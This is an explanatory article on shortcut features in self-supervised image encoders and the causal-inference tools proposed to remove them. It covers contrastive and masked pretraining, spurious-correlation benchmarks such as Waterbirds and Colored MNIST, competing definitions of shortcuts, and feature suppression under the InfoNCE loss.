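# Shortcut features in self-supervised learning and the causal methods proposed to remove them

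## Background: self-supervised encoders and the language of causal models

Self-supervised learning (SSL) trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The designer invents a task whose correct answers come from the data itself, such as filling in a missing piece of a photograph, and trains the network on it. The only purpose of this pretext task is to produce an encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector of features (the input's representation). Someone later uses the encoder for a downstream task, such as naming the bird in a photograph. An encoder can do well on its pretext task partly by relying on features, such as a picture's background, that may fail when the pictures change. Several research groups have proposed removing such features with tools from causal inference, the study of what happens when someone changes a variable instead of just observing it.

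### Training an encoder without labels

Image encoders mostly learn by matching views or by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. View matching trains the encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies, or views, of the same image. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced a simple version called SimCLR in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR creates each view with random changes, or augmentations: a crop resized to full size, a colour distortion and a blur. The two views form a positive pair. The encoder turns each view into a representation, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps that representation to the vector used in the loss. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the head and keep the encoder.

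If training rewarded only similarity, an encoder could match all pairs perfectly by giving every image the same useless vector, a failure called collapse. SimCLR prevents this with negatives, which are views of the other images in the same batch. Training pushes these away while pulling the positive pair together. A batch of 8,192 images provides 16,382 negatives for each positive pair.

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced BYOL, a method that uses no negative examples. An online network receives one view of an image and predicts the vector that a target network computes for another view. Only the online network is trained by gradient descent, and the target's weights are a slow-moving average of the online network's. Collapse is still possible, but Grill and colleagues never observed it in their experiments, and they offer a hypothesis about why,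 not a proof. The idea came from an odd finding. The features of a randomly initialised network gave only 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, but a second network trained to predict those features reached 18.8%.

DINO, introduced by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, also uses a pair of networks, called the student and the teacher. Each outputs a probability distribution, and training moves the student's distribution toward the teacher's. The teacher receives only large crops of an image, while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to predict from a small part of the image what the teacher computes from most of it. Two adjustments to the teacher's output help prevent collapse. Centring subtracts a running average, which stops one dimension from dominating,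 and sharpening stops the output from becoming uniform.

Reconstruction needs no pairs. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents the masked autoencoder (MAE), which cuts an image into patches and hides 75% of them at random. The encoder processes the remaining patches, a small decoder fills in the missing pixels, and the loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. MAE hides so many patches because, with only a few missing, a network could fill each gap by extending the lines and textures next to it. MAE also depends far less on augmentation than view matching does. Random cropping is enough, and adding colour changes made its features slightly worse.

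Recent large encoders combine the two approaches. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters to match whole views, as DINO does, and to predict the features of hidden patches. Their main training set contained 1.689 billion curated web images.

The choice of pretext task affects what the representation contains. Englert and Dubbelman (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, trained several kinds of encoder on the same video frames, with the same architecture and the same small number of updates. On ImageNet classification, a DINOv2-style encoder (DINOv2 is the predecessor of DINOv3) scored 62.2% and MAE scored 42.7%. MAE did better at estimating how the camera had rotated between frames, scoring 86.2% compared with 45.2% for the DINOv2-style encoder. MAE is known to keep improving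 over very long training, so the ImageNet gap holds only for this training budget, but it is harder to attribute the reversal between the two tasks to the budget.

### The contrastive loss, worked by hand

SimCLR's loss goes back to van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who named it InfoNCE. One view serves as the anchor, the target against which training compares everything else. Write $u$ for the anchor's vector, $v_0$ for the vector of its positive, and $v_1,\dots,v_K$ for the vectors of $K$ negatives. In the version that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) sets out, each candidate $v_i$, the positive included, gets a weight that grows with its similarity to the anchor:

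$$w_i = \exp(s(u,v_i)/\tau)$$

The loss for one anchor is the negative logarithm of the positive's share of the total weight:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{w_0}{w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_K}$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction), and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how much differences in similarity matter.

For example, at a temperature of 0.5, a positive with similarity 0.9 contributes exp(1.8) ≈ 6.05, and each of three negatives with similarity 0.1 contributes exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22. The positive's share of the total is 6.05 / (6.05 + 3 × 1.22) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.47.

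The fraction is the probability that a guesser using these similarities would pick the true positive out of four candidates. An encoder that could not tell the candidates apart would have a fraction of 1/4 and a loss of 1.39. Raising the positive's similarity to 1 lowers the loss only from 0.47 to about 0.40, whereas lowering the negatives' similarities from 0.1 to −0.5 reduces it to about 0.17. So once the positive's similarity is high, most of the remaining reduction in loss comes from telling images apart.

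Van den Oord and colleagues show that the ideal score is proportional to the ratio $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$, which measures how much more probable the candidate $x$ is given the anchor's context $c$ than in general. The ratio is defined without reference to birds or any other property that a later user might care about.

### Testing a frozen encoder

The usual test of a self-supervised encoder is the linear probe. The experimenter freezes the encoder, runs labelled images through it, and trains a linear classifier on the resulting vectors. Because the encoder is fixed, the classifier's accuracy measures how well a linear rule can predict the labels from the encoder's features. On ImageNet, SimCLR reached 76.5% in this test, BYOL 79.6% and DINO 80.1%, each with a different large network.

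A low linear-probe score does not show that the information is missing from the features. In speech, a linear probe on van den Oord and colleagues' features identified the phone (the basic unit of sound) with 64.6% accuracy, and adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised this to 72.5%. Kaiming He and colleagues found a bigger gap for MAE, from 73.5% with a linear probe to 84.9% after fine-tuning, which also updates the encoder's weights using the labels.

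Features that score high on one factor may still encode others. The same speech features that encoded the phones also identified the speaker, out of 251 people, with 97.4% accuracy. An image encoder can likewise represent both the bird and the background, and the labelled data then largely determines which of them the downstream classifier uses.

That becomes a problem under distribution shift, when the test data are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data. A spurious correlation is an association with the label that holds in the training data but not under the shift. Two artificial datasets are the standard small tests for it.

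Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Each image is labeled as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, but all four combinations occur. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (just over 1%) show a waterbird on land.

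Average accuracy can hide a total failure on a group that small, so researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across groups of test images that share a label and a spurious attribute. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on labels in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped the same kind of training early, average accuracy was only 3.5 points lower, at 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

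The measure needs some care in use:

- The mix of groups in the Waterbirds test set differs from the mix in the training set, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out. Average accuracies therefore depend on how a paper weights the groups. Worst-group accuracy does not.
- The classifier on top matters as well as the encoder. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained classifiers of different sizes on the features of one fixed network. A small classifier reached 73.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds. Classifiers large enough to fit every training image reached 57.6% at best.
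- A group can change on the inside. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a test in which the mix of species within the smallest group shifted. The worst-group accuracy of one earlier method, PDE, dropped by about 35%.

Colored MNIST is cruder and easier to calculate with. Arjovsky and colleagues built it for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the procedure. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled 0 and digits 5 to 9 are labelled 1, and then a random quarter of the labels are flipped. Each digit is coloured red or green according to its final label, but the colour is switched with probability 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test set.

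A classifier that uses only colour is therefore right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time at test. One that uses only shape is right 75% of the time everywhere, because of the flipped labels. Since colour is the better predictor in the training data, relying on it is not a statistical mistake, and more data of the same kind would not lead a learner to rely on shape instead.

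### Structural causal models and interventions

Predicting which correlations will break requires a description of how the data were generated. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. The prediction holds only while conditions stay the same. Bringing in more storks would break it, because the birth rate would not rise.

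A structural causal model (SCM) is a list of equations, one for each variable, stating how that variable gets its value from its direct causes and some independent random noise. Suppose a naturalist photographs birds at two sites, and let $S$ be the site, $X$ the background, $Y$ the type of bird and $I$ the finished image:

- $S := N_S$ (coast or inland, with equal probability)
- $X := f_X(S, N_X)$ (water with probability 0.9 on the coast, 0.1 inland)
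- $Y := f_Y(S, N_Y)$ (waterbird with probability 0.9 on the coast, 0.1 inland)
- $I := f_I(X, Y, N_I)$

The sign := gives each equation a direction: the right side produces the left side, and never the reverse. The model's graph has one arrow from each cause to its effect, so here $S \to X$, $S \to Y$, $X \to I$ and $Y \to I$. No arrow joins the bird and the background. For 1,000 photographs the equations give these expected counts:

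| Site | Background | Waterbirds | Landbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | Water | 405 | 45 |
| Coast | Land | 45 | 5 |
| Inland | Water | 5 | 45 |
| Inland | Land | 45 | 405 |

Of the 500 photographs with a water background, 410 show a waterbird, so P(Y = waterbird | X = water) is 0.82. This association arises because the site is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither causes the other. Within a single site, the association disappears. On the coast, for example, 90% of the birds are waterbirds whatever the background.

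An intervention, written do(X = water), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the model's equation for $X$ with the constant "water", which deletes the arrow from $S$ to $X$, and leaves every other equation unchanged. Here, that means pasting water behind all 1,000 birds. Five hundred of them are still waterbirds, so P(Y = waterbird | do(X = water)) is 0.5. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes conditioning from intervention by population: conditioning on X = water restricts attention to the photographs that happened to have water in them, while the intervention acts on all the photographs.

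The two quantities would be equal if the naturalist had chosen backgrounds by tossing a coin. They generally differ when there is a confounder, but if the confounder has been measured, a formula called backdoor adjustment can recover the interventional quantity from observational data.

The same notation can describe distribution shift as a change to one or more of the equations. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) depicts Colored MNIST this way, with an intervention on colour between the training and test sets.

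A collider is a variable with arrows pointing into it from two or more causes. The image $I$ is one, since both bird and background shape its pixels. Causes that are independent in the full data can become correlated when the data are selected on the collider. Suppose 1,000 photographs contain the four combinations of bird and background in equal numbers, and an editor keeps 90% of those where bird and background match and 10% of the rest. Of the 250 remaining photographs with water, 225 (90%) show waterbirds, up from 50% before the selection, even though bird and background have no common cause. Splitting the data by a third variable can thus create a spurious association if that variable is a collider, or remove one if it is a confounder.

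Waterbirds differs from both accounts because its makers chose each background according to the bird's label, so the arrow runs from $Y$ to $X$. Changing the label would change the background, but not vice versa.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares variants of Colored MNIST in which colour and label correlate for different reasons. In one, colour depends on the label; in another, the correlation comes from how the examples were selected; a third has a confounder. In both of the first two, the probability that an image with label 1 is green is 0.9 and 0.8 in the two training sets and 0.1 at test. That probability alone therefore does not identify the mechanism.

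Measuring more variables does not always settle which causal graph is right. If we reverse one arrow in the naturalist example, the graph becomes $X \to S \to Y$, where the background determines the site and the site determines the bird. This graph can reproduce every count in the table, but it implies that P(Y = waterbird | do(X = water)) is 0.82 instead of 0.5. We know the reversed graph is wrong because pasting water into a photo does not change where it was taken, but that knowledge comes from outside the table. Kaddour and colleagues warn that such causal assumptions often cannot be tested with the data at hand.

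## What makes a feature a shortcut when there are no labels

The usual account of shortcuts assumes a labelled task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Its toy example uses training images in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these images correctly, based on shape, number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or location. New images with the same arrangement cannot show which rule a network has learned. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network that learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer matched the category. People expect a classifier to use shape here, but Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended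 solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

Without labels, there are no categories to sort inputs into and no test that a rule could fail. Researchers in self-supervised learning have therefore defined shortcuts in several ways, often using the same words for different things. In the table, $Z$ is a feature of the input, $T$ is the correct answer to the pretext task, and $Y$ is a label that someone will want later.

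| Notion | $Z$ qualifies when | To check it, one needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut feature | $Z$ helps to predict $T$ but is not part of the structure the designer wanted the encoder to learn | the pretext task and the designer's aim |
| Spurious correlation | $Z$ predicts $Y$ in the training data, but not in the same way under the shift of interest | $Y$ and the shift |
| Confounded feature | $Z$ and $Y$ correlate because a third variable, the confounder, causes both | the causal graph |
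| Independent nuisance | $Z$ varies between inputs but is independent of $T$, $Y$ and their causes | $T$ and $Y$ |

One feature can fit several rows. The background in the naturalist's photographs correlates spuriously with the bird, shares a cause with it (the site), and may help an encoder match two views of a photograph. The notions are therefore easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

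### Shortcuts for the pretext task

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to take two patches of a photograph and choose which of the eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They hoped this would force the network to recognise objects and their parts. They foresaw that lines and textures running from one patch into the next would reveal the answer, so they left a gap of about half a patch between them and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

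This was not enough, because a search for patches with similar features still returned some matches that shared only their position in the frame. The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras this shrinks the green channel toward the centre of the image. The fringe between green and magenta therefore shows where a patch lay relative to the lens, and knowing this for two patches is enough to solve the pretext task.

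Doersch and colleagues then trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates directly. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best tenth makes any predictor look better, so a more useful comparison is with the error after they removed the green–magenta component, which was 0.321. Removing the colour fringes this way eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing. Their other remedy was to drop two of the three colour channels. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) describes a gentler remedy, which keeps some colour information by blurring the colour channels and leaving brightness sharp.

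Rotation prediction has a similar weakness. The network is trained to predict whether a photograph has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) point out that it can infer the angle from a logo or watermark. To measure the effect of such a cue, they added a small arrow to the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A linear classifier trained on the resulting features was 17.8% accurate at identifying the object, compared with 81.8% when the encoder had trained on clean images. With an artificial colour fringe instead of the arrow, accuracy was 19.3%.

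Of the categories in the table, the arrow fits only "shortcut feature". It reveals the rotation, so it is not an independent nuisance, but it has no connection with the object's class, causal or otherwise. The later classifier fails because the encoder learned little about objects, not because the arrow misleads the classifier about them.

In view matching, the correct answer is the identity of the image, so any feature that stays the same across two views and differs between images can reveal it. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and that colour histograms alone are enough to distinguish images. They conjectured that an encoder trained only on crops uses this. Their ablation supports the conjecture but does not prove it. When they raised the strength of random colour distortion from one-eighth to full, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet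 rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a supervised network trained with the same distortions fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Colour seems to have helped slightly with classifying objects, and to have done harm mainly by making views easy to match.

Colour distortion works poorly without cropping. In a separate ablation cited by *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), distortion with cropping reached 56.3%, and distortion alone reached 18.8%. Without cropping, both copies of an image have every outline in the same place, which presumably makes them easy to match.

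Another shortcut in SimCLR came from batch normalisation rather than from the images. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch. If each processor computes its own averages, both views of an image share them, and the encoder can use this shared information to match pairs without learning better features. Chen and colleagues prevented this by computing the averages across all processors.

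### Spurious, confounded or merely irrelevant

A spurious correlation is not always a shortcut feature. If an encoder were trained on Colored MNIST with the rotation task, colour would not help it predict the angle, because rotating a digit leaves its colour unchanged. Colour still predicts the digit's label in the training sets and misleads at test. This correlation does not come from a confounder either, since each digit's colour was chosen according to its label.

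In statistics, "spurious" usually describes any correlation that arises by chance or from a third variable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example that is spurious in this sense but not in the machine-learning sense. The moon's phase affects both tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two correlate although neither affects the other. This correlation is confounded but stable, so a model could still predict the tides fairly well from the light on next year's data.

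Bell and Wang surveyed machine-learning papers on spuriousness and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers more often objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, differed from what a human would use, or caused social harm.

The confounder in the naturalist's graph is the site, not the background. Backdoor adjustment averages over the confounder, so anyone who mistakes the background for the confounder will adjust for the wrong variable.

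Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, deliberately created an independent nuisance. Their videos show a handwritten digit moving across a photograph, and the encoder was trained to match a stretch of video with a later image. In one condition, the later image kept the digit but had a random background and position. Because the background didn't help with matching, the encoder discarded it. A linear classifier on the encoder's features got the background's class wrong 88.6% of the time, close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

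When the second view, a later image, shared both the digit and the background, the background error fell to 53.9%, but the digit error rose from 16.8% to 88.2%. Changing only how the second view was constructed had made the background, previously a nuisance, into a shortcut.

In view matching, a factor can be a shortcut even if it is unrelated to every label of interest. A speck of dust that appears in only one photograph is unrelated to what the photograph shows, but a model can use it to match two views of that photograph. Such a factor is harmless only if it varies independently between the views.

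### Two definitions and what it takes to check them

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of shortcut features. Recent attempts to define them mostly start from a known target. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes spurious correlations as patterns that predict the training label but are irrelevant to the target function. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses "shortcut learning" for cases where an instruction-following robot relies on a visual cue that accompanied the instruction in training, instead of on the instruction.

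A more exact definition uses conditional independence. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into two parts, $z_c$ and $z_s$. They call $z_c$ the core feature and $z_s$ the spurious feature if

$$z_s \not\perp y \mid z_c \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_s \perp y \mid z_c \ \text{ in deployment.}$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". In training, the spurious feature carries information about the target $y$ that the core feature lacks, but in deployment it carries no such information. Tanaka and colleagues study how to choose optimisation algorithms, but the definition is not specific to that subject.

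Read literally, the definition excludes both standard datasets for spurious correlation, Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. If the bird's own pixels in a Waterbirds image determine whether it is a waterbird, the background adds no further information about the label, even in the training data, so the training condition fails. Colored MNIST fails the deployment condition because its test colours point to the wrong label nine times in ten, so reversing the colour rule would predict the label well. To include both datasets, the definition would have to let the core feature be an imperfect estimate of the bird, and require only that the relation between $z_s$ and $y$ changes in deployment.

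The difficulty is more basic for an encoder, because before anyone has chosen a downstream task there is no $y$, no deployment distribution, and no basis for splitting the input. The pretext answer could replace $y$. This works for some watermarks, which reveal an image's rotation in the pretraining data but don't help on photographs that lack them. It doesn't work for chromatic aberration, which would reveal patch positions just as well in new photographs from the same cameras. Chromatic aberration is an undesirable shortcut because nobody wants the encoder for locating patches, and testing the pretext task under new conditions would not detect it.

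*Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition meant for unlabelled data: a feature is spurious if it correlates strongly with core features in most training examples but is not useful for downstream tasks. Checking this requires no labels during pretraining, but it does require a downstream task against which to judge usefulness. The task also determines which feature is core, since the paper's formal setup defines the core feature as the one that determines the task's labels.

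Unlabelled data can confirm the correlation between the two features if someone can measure both. But correlation is symmetric, so the naturalist cannot tell whether the bird or the background is core by taking more photographs. An example from Hamidieh and colleagues has the same symmetry. In images with several objects, a large object may keep the encoder from learning a small one, and they count the large object as spurious if the task concerns only the small one. If the task concerned only the large object, the small one would be the candidate for removal.

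### Is any feature spurious before someone chooses a task?

Minderer and colleagues observe that for any potential shortcut, one could conceive of a downstream task that depends on it, such as watermark detection. They therefore define shortcuts purely by the pretext task, as easily learned features that predict its answer and allow the network to stop learning. This is broader than the definition in the table, since it includes a dog's eyes, which may reveal an image's orientation and also be useful later. The argument behind their choice has four premises:

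1. To call a feature spurious is to claim that it predicts some target in one set of data and fails to do so in another.
2. Nobody has fixed the target when the encoder trains.
3. For any feature that varies between inputs, some possible task has that feature as its label.
4. The unlabelled data and the pretext loss are the same whichever task comes later.

It follows that nothing available during pretraining can determine whether a feature is spurious.

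Premise 1 holds for spurious correlations but not for every notion in the table. An arrow in the corner is a shortcut for rotation prediction whatever happens to the encoder afterwards, and the site affects both background and bird whether or not anyone trains a classifier. These facts are compatible with the argument's claim that they don't, by themselves, show what an encoder should discard. Premise 4 is hard to dispute, so the argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3.

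The background example supports premise 3 well. Suppose the naturalist wants to classify habitats instead of birds. The background is now the evidence, and the bird is the shortcut. Guessing water for waterbirds and land for landbirds would be right for 82% of the photographs, but would fail whenever a bird was outside its usual habitat.

Tian and colleagues' experiment shows the same reversal. When the two views shared only the background, the encoder was useless for classifying digits, with an error of 88.6%. Its error in classifying backgrounds was 51.7%, not far above a supervised network's 45.3%.

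The same thing happens with ordinary photographs. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that several encoders, including SimCLR, gave similar vectors to pictures of fish mainly because of the people in the pictures rather than the fish. On a task with 16 classes of fish, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% when the test set included only pictures with people and had rebalanced classes. Kauffmann and colleagues add that features for detecting people may be useful for many other tasks.

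Hospital marks look like a harder case for premise 3. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. Few people would train a medical encoder to find metal tokens, but someone auditing a pooled dataset might well want to know where each scan came from, and the token is excellent evidence of that.

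This case also shows that choosing a task is not enough to decide whether a feature is a shortcut. Suppose the task is detecting pneumonia, and the classifier stays in the same hospitals with the same mix of patients. The token is then informative, as any base rate is, and using it improves the average prediction. The correlation becomes spurious when the classifier moves to a new hospital or the mix of patients changes. A physician may still object to a diagnosis based on a token, but that objection is about relevance and would stand even if the predictions never got worse.

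Encoders can learn to use such marks before anyone has chosen a diagnosis to predict. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on the features of PubMedCLIP, an encoder pretrained on medical images without diagnostic labels. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy with the two classes weighted equally, but it flagged 40% of the COVID-negative scans from the more varied of its two data sources as positive. In the pairs of COVID-positive scans they examined, the similarity came from text-like annotations on the images. PubMedCLIP's pretext task is to match images with text, and annotations are often useful for that task.

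### Features that no plausible task needs

One reply is that premise 3 relies too heavily on the word "possible". Few people seem to need to know where a patch lay relative to the lens, though a forensic analyst might, to check whether part of a photograph came from somewhere else. Premise 2 is also too strong for most real projects, because the designer usually knows roughly what kinds of task to expect, even without knowing the exact one.

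Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, put this reply in exact form. Instead of fixing one task, the designer decides which inputs to treat as equivalent, such as a photograph and a slightly brighter copy. The family of tasks then contains every label $Y$ whose probabilities are the same for equivalent inputs:

$$x \sim x' \;\Rightarrow\; p(Y \mid x) = p(Y \mid x')$$

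Let $M$ be a function that gives two inputs the same value exactly when they are equivalent. The encoder can discard everything about $X$ except $M(X)$ without worsening the best possible prediction on any task in the family. If $X$ is 1,000 fair coin flips and the tasks ignore their order, $M(X)$ is the number of heads, which takes at most 10 bits to store instead of 1,000. Dubois and colleagues built an image compressor on this principle. On ImageNet, it used less than a thousandth of the bits that JPEG needs, with no loss of classification accuracy.

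This refutes the strongest form of the argument, because a designer can know that a feature is useless without knowing the exact task. But the designer still has to choose which inputs to treat as equivalent, which amounts to choosing a whole family of tasks. Treating photographs that differ only in background as equivalent, for example, excludes habitat classification from that family. The division of latent factors into content and style in causal models also depends on which tasks matter.

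Anyone who uses standard augmentations makes this choice implicitly, and it can be wrong for ordinary tasks. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) added random rotation to the augmentations of MoCo, another contrastive method. Accuracy at identifying an image's rotation fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, and object accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 81.0% to 79.4%. SimCLR distorts colour to block a shortcut, but colour is important for telling bird species apart.

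In practice, encoders keep some information about the properties their augmentations change. When Chen and colleagues included rotation in pretraining, a classifier identified the rotation from the encoder's representation 67.6% of the time. Accuracy was only 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, when the classifier used the output of the projection head, which they discard after training.

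An encoder may not need to lose a shortcut feature completely to learn others. In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) overlaid digits on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested the encoder on both the objects and the digits. With SimCLR's standard augmentations, object accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 86.2% on photographs without digits, and digit accuracy was 86.7%. They then used a second network that learned to alter the views, and it obscured the digits in some of them. Object accuracy rose to 69.3% and digit accuracy to 94.3%. When they overlaid letters instead of digits, letter accuracy rose from 94.1% to 96.9%, but object accuracy fell from 74.8% to 71.9%.

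## Why self-supervised objectives reward shortcuts

When Tamkin and colleagues overlaid digits on photographs, SimCLR learned much less about the objects in them, even though the objects were still visible. Researchers call this feature suppression, where an encoder learns some of the predictive features in its data and ignores others. This happens partly because encoders that learn different features can reach an equally low loss. The augmentations, the choice of negatives and the order in which gradient descent finds features then help determine which ones the encoder learns.

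### Encoders that tie at the lowest loss

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss and still discard a feature completely. In their model, $n$ independent features $z^1,\dots,z^n$, such as shape and colour, produce each image. An encoder suppresses feature $j$ if the distribution of its output vectors does not depend on $z^j$. It distinguishes feature $j$ if different values of $z^j$ always produce separate sets of vectors.

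The proof looks at the loss as the number of negatives goes to infinity. Apart from constants, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of one image and $x^-$ is a view of a random image. The first term, alignment, is zero when both views of an image always get the same vector. The second, uniformity, is lowest when the vectors spread evenly over the unit sphere.

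Now assume that each feature is evenly spread over a sphere of the same dimension, and that views of different images never coincide. Let $f_k$ be the encoder that recovers $z^k$ from any view and outputs only $z^k$. Two views of an image then get the same vector, and the vectors spread evenly over the sphere, so both terms are at their minimum for every $k$. The encoder $f_1$, which distinguishes feature 1 and suppresses feature 2, therefore has the same loss as $f_2$, which does the opposite.

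The theorem relies on strong assumptions, including that each feature alone is rich enough to tell all images apart, which a palette of ten colours could not do. It also shows only that the loss allows feature suppression, not that training causes it. Finally, it applies to the vectors used to compute the loss, whereas a linear probe usually tests the representation before the projection head, and that representation can retain more information.

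Robinson and colleagues therefore also tested trained encoders, using Trifeature, a set of artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten values each. Across 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings, lower InfoNCE loss correlated with lower error on colour but higher error on shape and texture. Across seven encoders trained on photographs with digits overlaid, lower loss similarly correlated with lower error on the digits but higher error on the content of the photographs. The encoders differed in more than their loss, so these correlations do not show that lowering the loss caused the higher errors, but they do make the loss a poor guide for choosing between encoders.

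Methods that share this loss suppress features to different degrees. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, trained SimCLR and MoCo-v2 on Trifeature. Linear probes identified colour perfectly with both methods, but shape with 44% accuracy for SimCLR and 85% for MoCo-v2. They also built images with a CIFAR-10 photograph in three channels and a handwritten digit in a fourth. SimCLR's features gave 99% accuracy on the digits and 10% on the objects, which is chance level. MoCo-v2's features gave 98% and 77%.

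Zhang and colleagues find a related problem in CLIP, OpenAI's encoder for matching images with text, which gives very similar vectors to a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right. CLIP averaged 20.0% on MMVP, a benchmark built around such distinctions. It is less clear whether this is suppression in the same sense, because if the texts paired with the images seldom mention which way an animal faces, direction would not have helped CLIP match them.

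### Harder negatives exchange one feature for another

The choice of negatives gives the designer some control. Training pushes each negative away from the anchor with a force proportional to its weight in the InfoNCE sum, and the temperature determines how unequal these weights are. If two negatives have similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 to the anchor, the first gets about four times the weight of the second at a temperature of 0.5, and about 1,100 times at 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that the encoder represents as most similar to the anchor. For an encoder that relies on colour, these are images of the same colour, which it can separate only by using another feature.

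Robinson and colleagues found that an encoder trained with easy negatives represented colour well but shape and texture badly. They made the contrastive task harder by lowering the temperature and by sampling more negatives similar to the anchor. Both changes improved the encoder's features for shape and texture but worsened its features for colour.

A second theorem explains the exchange. If the positive and all the negatives for an anchor always share the value of some feature, even if that value changes from one anchor to the next, then every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. In the naturalist's case, each batch would contain only water scenes or only land scenes. To minimise the loss, the encoder has to spread each kind of photograph evenly over the whole sphere. Water and land photographs then have the same distribution of vectors, so a vector carries no information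 about the background.

Hard negatives only approximate this condition, because they share most but not all of a feature's value. But the theorem shows why the pressure that makes an encoder learn a new feature can also make it lose one it had already learned.

### A few bits can be enough

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, measured suppression using features whose strength they could control. In one experiment, they overlaid a handwritten digit at nine fixed places on each ImageNet photograph and varied the number of different digit images. As that number grew, linear probes on SimCLR's features got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising objects, while a network trained on the object labels hardly changed. With more digit images, each one appears on fewer photographs and is more useful for telling them apart, until it almost identifies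 the photograph.

In another experiment, Chen, Luo and Li used a random binary code, rather than a picture, as the competing feature. They added each image's code as extra channels and kept it the same in both views. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Different contrastive losses, larger batches and MoCo's stored negatives did not prevent this.

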